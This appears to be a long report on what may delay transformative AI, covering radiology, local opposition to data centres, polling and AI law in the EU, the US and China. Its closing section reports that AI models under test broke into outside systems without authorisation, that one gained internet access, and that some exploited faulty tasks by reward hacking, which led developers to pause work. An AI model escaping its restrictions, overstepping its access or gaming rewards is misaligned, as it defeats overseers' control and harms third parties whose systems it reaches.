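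A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. If AI took over all of that reading and the other 64% of their work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had risen by 56%. A rise that large is possible, since the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital images. But some radiologists work from home and read scans nearly all day, and AI could replace far more than 36% of their work.

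Employment is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has spread in radiology. If AI makes each radiologist faster and doctors order more scans, the number of radiologists can rise while AI use grows quickly.

### Which obstacle causes the delay?

In Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says they could already replace a great many radiologists with AI in some circumstances if regulations allowed it. Jack Brunner, who runs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both have an interest in the question, because Katz has to pay radiologists and Brunner is a radiologist.

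| Obstacle | Software that helps a radiologist | Software that replaces the final reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Usually a small delay | A large delay, because the standard of proof is much higher |
| Liability | A small delay, because a doctor signs the report | A large delay where malpractice insurers refuse cover |
| Payment | Some delay if the hospital gets no extra fee | Blocks most use for Medicare and Medicaid patients |
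| Weak performance | A large delay for tools that do little or fail in new hospitals | A large delay, with no doctor to catch mistakes |

Removing one obstacle would achieve little for software that replaces the final reading. If the FDA approved such a program, a hospital that used it would still lose its Medicare payment and might have no malpractice cover. Better performance would make approval easier and might persuade insurers to offer cover, but officials would still have to change the payment rules.

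## Local opposition to AI data centres

Opposition to data centres can delay the date when training transformative AI becomes feasible. Developers train and run AI models on the computers in these buildings, so a developer with fewer of them has less computation for training. By contrast, the Medicare rule that keeps software from making the final reading of a scan does not stop anyone from training better software.

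### What residents object to and what they can do

Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of open land. They fear that utilities will build power lines and substations for a data centre and charge everyone for them. Many sites also use water for cooling. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use only as much water as producing one almond, but a large site handles enough queries for the water to add up. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) cites a project that used 29 million gallons in 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure.

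Most opposition groups begin with a few neighbours who object to a single proposal, write letters and speak at council meetings, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. National organisations such as the Sierra Club, an environmental group, provide paid staff and money for lawsuits. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups have fought pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) recounts. Politicians of both parties have joined the opposition. Republicans tend to object to tax breaks and strain on the electricity grid, and Democrats to environmental damage.

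Opponents have several ways to stop or slow a project:

| Power | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Towns and counties | Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from its zoning rules in 2024 and ended a $1.5 billion project |
| Local elections | Voters | Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre |
| Lawsuits | Residents' groups | At least three suits held up a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia |
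| Grid connection | State regulators and grid operators | Texas stopped approving connections in August 2026 |
| Environmental permits | State agencies | New York stopped issuing them to large data centres in July 2026 |
| Tax exemptions | State legislatures | New York's governor wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for very large sites |

A developer that wants to build a data centre on farmland usually needs the local council to rezone the land, so opponents only have to persuade the council to refuse. New York's driving law gave the taxi drivers the same advantage. President Trump supports data centres, but he has little control over local zoning decisions.

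### Blocked, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch also publishes the most widely quoted counts of affected projects. It belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI developers and other American technology firms, according to Exponent (2025). Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it benefits if developers believe that local politics is a serious risk. The table combines its annual figures, as reported by Industrial Info Resources (2026), with those in its *Q1 2026* (2026) and the later ones in Tom's Hardware.

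| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | Not given |
| 2024 | 15 | Not given |
| 2025 | 48 (31 cancelled, 17 delayed) | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. A withdrawn project still counts as blocked if the developer proposes a similar one nearby. A project counts as delayed if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch acknowledges that other problems, such as a shortage of power, often contribute to blocked and delayed projects.

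This rule made a large difference in Data Center Watch's first report, which covered the period to March 2025 and valued the blocked projects at $18 billion. One project in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of that. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support. The developer of another blocked project, in Virginia, returned to the original site with a smaller building. Without these two projects, the blocked total was about $3.3 billion. The report also valued delayed projects at $46 billion, but nearly $4 billion of that came from two projects that had already won the main local vote.

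The consultancy Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the value of blocked, withdrawn and stalled projects at more than $170 billion by about May 2026, which is lower than the $286 billion that Data Center Watch's totals for 2025 and early 2026 add up to. Carbon Direct also finds that the communities likely to suffer most from data centres are the least represented among those that have stopped one. Some developers may therefore be moving their projects to places where residents have less influence.

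### The Texas pause

Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and told regulators to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), suspended "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power it could supply to large new users. It also barred data centres of 75 megawatts (MW) or more from switching on.

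The order does not cover the whole state. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso, where developers have been building several large sites. The order may also not apply to a data centre that generates all its own power and never connects to the grid.

In August, more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, were waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid. They had requested a total of 474 GW, five times ERCOT's record peak demand. Many of these projects were speculative. The head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the requested demand would never come to Texas. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, with a combined demand of 66 GW, in the top tier of Batch Zero and excluded 373 projects that had requested 302 GW. The queue is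 therefore much larger than the amount of construction the pause has delayed.

On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some construction permits went through anyway until the agency shut down its automated filing system. The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, after eight weeks, and soon gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

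The grid pause has lasted longer, with no public sign as of 28 November that it had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT sent developers more than 250 questions, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had responded by early December. Only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT is due to finish the audit on 10 December, so it's too early to know whether any project will lose its connection as a result.

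The delay could become much longer after Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, becomes governor in January. She has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. If that takes until the end of its regular session in May, the pause will have lasted ten months. Some projects would lose less time than that, because they also have to wait for buildings and power lines. Before Abbott's order, ERCOT had also planned to audit some proposals (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*).

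### Moratoria in New York and elsewhere

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in July 2026. For up to a year, the state will issue no environmental permits to new data centres that use 50 MW or more, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and schools. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. The effect on AI training is probably small, because developers had not chosen New York for their largest sites. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) cites a count of only six data centres planned in the state in February.

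Legislators in 14 states introduced bills for moratoriums on data centres in the first three months of the year. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

Many local moratoria apply where nobody has yet proposed a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line. These measures delay no projects at first, but they leave developers fewer alternative sites when another town rejects a project.

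### Ballot measures and polls

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured tighter limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

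Most of the measures were milder than an outright ban. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted to ban construction. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The site that used 29 million gallons in 15 months averaged about 64,000 a day, so the ban would not have applied to it.

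National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that several measures are temporary (180 days, for example) or apply only to larger sites. The usual limit in the Midwest was 25 MW, which would allow a small data centre but effectively ban the largest AI sites. Meta, for example, has agreed to buy 7 GW for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, 280 times that limit.

State law often protects projects that are already approved, so the ballot measures will mostly affect data centres that would have opened some years from now. American reactor builders lacked this protection in the 1970s.

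Polls also find widespread opposition to nearby data centres. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building them in their communities, and a survey Heatmap published in August found 75%. The Pew Research Center asked a milder question and found that six in ten would not be comfortable with a new one in their area. In Ohio, where voters passed 21 of the November measures, an Ohio Northern University poll found that 55% of adults opposed construction in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on power use, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

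### How much has opposition held back?

Developers have continued to build quickly. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that nearly 6 GW of data centre capacity opened in 2025 and another 5 GW was under construction early in 2026. Sightline also estimated that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might open late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Opposition accounts for only part of that estimate, which also includes the effects of power shortages and permits.

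The largest cloud companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital investment in 2026. Data Center Watch counts $198 billion worth of projects as disrupted in the first half of the year, but a large site takes years to build. If developers had planned to spend that money evenly over five years, the disrupted spending would be about $40 billion a year, or 5% of the 2026 total. The real loss in 2026 is probably smaller, because some of these projects will still go ahead, some will move, and others might have failed anyway. But if opponents keep stopping projects at this rate, the losses will add up over time.

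When other inputs are scarcer than sites, blocking a site may not reduce computing capacity. A developer with enough chips for three sites and permission for four can lose one site and still use all its chips, but if it had permission for only three, it would have nowhere to put a third of them. Sightline found that developers who had secured power and electrical equipment early were opening sites rapidly. This suggests that in early 2026 supply contracts mattered more than local opposition for many projects.

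Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre used 59 without permits, and Amazon has permission for a gas plant with 35. These developers depend instead on how quickly manufacturers can deliver turbines, and the air pollution gives residents another reason to object.

### What slower growth would do to the training date

The number of years that developers need to increase their computation by a factor of X is

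years = ln X ÷ ln g

where g is the factor by which computation grows each year. Suppose that a transformative model needs 100 times as much computation as today's models, and that opposition halves g from 5 to 2.5.

| | Fivefold growth | 2.5-fold growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation alone | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 2.2 years |
| With algorithms also improving threefold a year | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 7 months |

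Better algorithms shorten the delay because they keep reducing the computation needed, even if developers have few data centres. Like the earlier formula for chip controls, the calculation leaves out any slowdown in algorithm research.

The threefold improvement in algorithms is an estimate from Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's model, and the other inputs are assumptions. The review's 10.7-fold growth in effective computation implies about 3.6-fold growth in computation itself, somewhat slower than the fivefold growth assumed here. If opposition halved the 3.6-fold rate, the hundredfold gain would take 2.7 years instead of 1.9, a delay of about ten months.

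Nothing so far suggests that opposition has halved the growth rate of developers' computation. To do so, it would have to become more effective every year, leaving developers with half the computation they would otherwise have had after one year and an eighth after three. A one-time loss of 5% causes much less delay, about eight days if computation grows 10.7-fold a year. Opposition has therefore probably delayed the date when training becomes feasible by a few weeks at most.

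Local opposition could have a larger effect later in the decade, when the sites that developers are now failing to get approved would have opened. Developers have been able to move because most restrictions are local. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on construction until strong regulations are in place (McGuire, *The Coming AI Backlash*). A moratorium would leave developers with only their existing sites and whatever they could build abroad.

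### Does faster progress provoke more resistance?

Leicht argued that faster AI progress provokes more backlash, which then slows progress. The first half of the argument has some support. Data Center Watch counted 142 opposition groups in March 2025 and 396 at the end of that year, and Fortune (2026) reports 833 by the end of March 2026. The first count covered only 28 states, so comparing it with later counts exaggerates the growth, but the number more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. It then rose only to 843 in the second quarter, while the number of disrupted projects fell. One quarter is too short to show that the movement has peaked, especially with the November votes still to come.

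Leicht expected people to react against machines that took over their work and personal relationships. Most data centre opponents are reacting to construction, and they might object just as strongly to a warehouse that used as much power. Faster AI progress still increases this kind of opposition, because it encourages companies to build more data centres. But companies can reduce opposition by paying more of the costs. Virginia now makes them pay for transmission lines built only for their sites, and the utility supplying Meta's Hyperion data centre says Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

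Little evidence yet supports the second half of Leicht's claim, that backlash slows AI development. Spending and capacity have continued to grow. Restrictions may even help the largest developers, because approved sites become more valuable when new ones are hard to get, and smaller competitors that arrive later have to pay more for space.

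## Public opinion and AI law since 2023

Most Americans now expect AI to do more harm than good, but few of the Western laws passed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 let anyone stop a release. When AI products reached Europe late, the laws involved were mostly older ones on privacy and competition. Keeping an AI product off the market usually requires action by a state, a national government or the European Union, while opponents of a data centre often need to persuade only a local council.

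### What people think of AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that chose their respondents at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though the size of the gap depended on the question. Three of them show how much:

| Survey | Adults | Question | Negative | Positive |
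|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

Pew's positive figure is low partly because respondents could say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The trend is easier to interpret than the level. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that only 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the increase came in the next two years, but concern among younger adults is still rising and has reached 55%.

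Questions about catastrophe are even more sensitive to wording. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33% of people surveyed by Ipsos rated the risk of human extinction from AI as high. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 50% of those Ipsos surveyed thought AI was good for them personally, so many people who think AI harms society are content to use it.

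Pew Research Center surveyed about 42,000 adults in 36 countries outside the United States between February and May 2026. With the United States included, a median of 37% of adults across countries were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited (*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Israel was the only country where more people were excited than concerned. From 2025 to 2026, the concerned share rose by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland and 7 in the Netherlands.

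Gallup also polled 37 countries and found what looks like the opposite, with more adults feeling positive about AI than negative in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two polls can both be right, because a person may like AI on the whole and still worry about how much of daily life it is taking over. Both also found that worry is greatest in rich countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in the West. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55% of people in high-income countries expect AI to reduce jobs, against 36% in middle-income ones. Rich countries usually adopt new technologies first, so a backlash there would matter more to the impact date than the worldwide average suggests.

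### How much AI matters to voters

Dislike of AI has not stopped people from using it. In its March results, Quinnipiac reported that Americans' use of AI was increasing "while views on it sour." Dislike has also not made AI a leading political issue, though estimates of its importance vary greatly depending on what pollsters ask.

In a New York Times and Siena University poll of September 2026, 11 of more than 1,500 voters (under 1%) named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A month later, 44% of registered voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy (Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues very important but name only one as the most important.

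The parties had also given voters little choice on AI. In the September poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). El País (Uruguay)'s *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* reports that the other 18% had no preference, compared with 3% on immigration. A politician who passes a strict AI law under these conditions can't be sure of getting credit for it.

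### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Some of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centres, and the public had been growing warier of AI all year, so the election is a natural test of whether a backlash against AI can change who governs.

The midterms are a poor test, though, because voters were more concerned about the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters, about nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote, while about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that only 23% called AI a crucial factor, and 33% a major one. That question also covered data centres (The Free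 Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*), so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

Party loyalty also seems to have influenced votes more than views on AI did. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community chose Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans also opposed one, and those who did still voted mainly for Republicans.

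The results of campaign spending are equally hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival groups. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Its higher win rate is weak evidence of public opinion because many of its candidates ran in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

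Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the chief author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The group also had setbacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after employees objected. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

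The new Congress will probably investigate AI companies before it restricts them. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) therefore expects narrow bipartisan measures, on subjects such as privacy or children's use of chatbots, and more laws from the states. McGuire thinks the pressure will become irresistible by the 2028 presidential election, when he expects AI to be the most important issue. If he is right, federal rules strict enough to delay AI might not arrive before 2029.

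### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the new laws. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, so hostility to chatbots was not its original cause.

Part of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

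The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to stop a general-purpose model but does not require approval before sale, so a developer can release a model without asking and officials must find grounds to intervene. Officials also need time to do this, and the evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

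So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Officials normally send such requests before they open formal proceedings, so the Commission is probably not close to restricting a model.

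### Rules that were themselves delayed

The AI Act is much stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, sets insurance prices or decides who gets a loan. Companies will have to show that these systems meet detailed requirements before selling them. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for most of these uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

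In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the models on sale when the first duties begin will have had over 20 times as much as those on sale at the original date.

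The postponement could even speed up some releases. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date generally escapes the requirements unless it later changes the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterwards. The EU relaxed its timetable even though people in Sweden, Poland and the Netherlands had become noticeably more worried about AI over the previous year.

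Europe can act quickly against a product that hardly anyone will defend. The same amending law banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, four months after the law entered into force. Sellers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

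### What American law requires

California and New York have passed the best-known American laws on advanced AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law, like California's, relies mainly on disclosure.

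Disclosure takes a developer little time, but it could still cause delay indirectly if a published safety plan commits the company to tests that take months or gives its critics grounds to sue.

The federal government has tried harder to limit state AI laws than to write its own. In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House again proposed overriding them. The Senate vote is some evidence that politicians fear appearing lenient toward AI companies, though governors had also lobbied against the ban to protect their own powers.

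In September 2026, while some developers were calling for slower AI development, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called a constitution.

| Measure | Start | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Yes, by restricting access to the market |
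| EU rules for high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, once they apply |
| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | December 2026 | Yes, for that kind of product |
| California's safety law | January 2026 | No, it relies on disclosure and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No, it relies on disclosure and fines |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No, it is voluntary |

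*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* predicted that professionals would win rules to protect their jobs, but most of the measures in the table are about safety, disclosure or fairness. Few of their provisions reserve work for doctors or lawyers, perhaps because older licensing laws already do that.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for using the data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for opting out of the use of personal data.

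The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of the sudden ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made much more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

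Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reports less dramatic results. Inexperienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, so it is hard to say that the ban reduced output overall. The ban lasted only four weeks, many people could evade it, and few firms had built ChatGPT into their work in early 2023, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a lasting ban.

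### AI products that reached Europe late

Several companies released AI products in the EU months after the United States. The reasons they gave are only partly confirmed.

| Product | United States | EU | Gap | Law involved | Evidence that the law was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection | Good: Ireland's regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information |
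| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None clearly | Weak |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection | Good for the last nine months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act | Moderate |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act | Mostly Apple's own account |

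In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' posts, and Meta said it could not launch its assistant in Europe without those posts. By then the assistant had been available to Americans for nine months, and no regulator has confirmed that it caused that earlier delay.

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to let competitors' products work with theirs. Apple said complying might weaken its users' privacy and security. The relevant rules did not apply to Macs, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on them from October 2024, which supports Apple's claim that the Act delayed it on iPhones. But the March release also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so most Europeans would have had little use for the software much earlier. Apple also had a motive to exaggerate, because it wants the EU to change the law.

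The EU adopted its data protection rules in 2016 and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, both before ChatGPT's release. A backlash against AI therefore cannot explain why these laws exist, although public concern may have made regulators quicker to use them. The delays also affected individual companies more than the technology, since Europeans outside Italy who were waiting for Bard or Meta AI could use ChatGPT, a close substitute, throughout.

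### Approval in China

China has come closer than the EU or the United States to requiring chatbots to be approved before sale. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot that March but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, so most people waited five and a half months. Not all of the wait was regulatory delay, because Baidu was still improving the bot during that time. Most of the wait also came before the rules took effect, and later products would not have had to wait for officials to write the rules.

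Chinese regulators can also make companies withdraw AI features. Before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off custom agents that imitated people, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Users lose these agents, but the companies can keep training the models behind them.

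### Job protection by contract

Unions can limit automation without legislation. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under its agreement with the studios, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not make writers use it. A studio that gave a writer an AI draft to rework had to disclose that AI had produced it, and could not use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Studios could still experiment with AI scripts, but they would save less money.

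The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, won a ban on fully automated terminals in 2018. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it kept the ban in a contract that runs until September 2030, and employers agreed to add union jobs when they install some kinds of semi-automated crane. The ban will by then have lasted at least 12 years, far longer than any delay to an AI product in Europe.

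Experience at West Coast ports suggests that the ban has delayed automation by less than 12 years. The separate union there accepted automation in 2008, and terminal operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated some of their terminals. They have left most unautomated because the equipment is expensive and does not always move containers faster. East Coast employers would probably have left many terminals unautomated even without the ban.

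About 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so contracts like these can protect few of them. California's ban on dismissal by AI alone also covers workers without a union, but it restricts only how an employer makes the decision, so a manager can still dismiss somebody because software now does the work.

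## AI developers' own pauses and withheld models

In 2026 the companies that build the most advanced AI stopped some of their training and held back finished models, although no regulator had ordered them to. These decisions are the most direct evidence of how much delay comes from doubts about alignment and reliability. Many of the decisions followed incidents in which models under test broke into outside computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed at least one such incident between July and September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

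### What the developers stopped

Training a large model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for completing them. A developer can interrupt either stage, or finish the model and limit who may use it.

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies, mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

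| When (2026) | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From February | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Mythos | Its hacking ability | About 4 months | Use by Anthropic and selected partners |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | Many tasks were faulty or rewarded cheating | About a month | Tasks returned once fixed |
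| July to August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Models had reached real systems during tests | Several weeks | Tests and most training resumed by 31 August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company | 2 weeks | Smaller runs continued |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence of alignment | Start date unclear | The run went ahead |
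| 7 August | OpenAI | Some development, and the release, of GPT-6 Astra | Its hacking ability might be "Critical" | About 4 weeks | Limited release from 3 September |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models | A model in training gained limited internet access | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Open-ended | |
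| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | Due to start in January |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Weak safeguards against misuse | Open-ended | Limited internal use |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice, for a total of 25 days, but neither pause was complete. In August the company continued with smaller training runs and used them to see how its models behaved before starting the largest run (Fortune, 2026). Many experiments with Astra waited longer, until engineers had moved them to more isolated computers.

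OpenAI ended its September pause after using teams of its own AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted systems. The agents found several, which engineers then closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI made the restart public only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, when it also said that it had barred the models from the internet (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

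Anthropic's April freeze happened because some of its practice tasks allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the work. Staff were producing tasks faster than anyone could check them, and during the freeze they found problems in more than 10% of them. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model would take harmful actions to get a high score, while the company's ordinary models were much less likely to. Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself, but the result suggests that the month-long freeze improved alignment somewhat.

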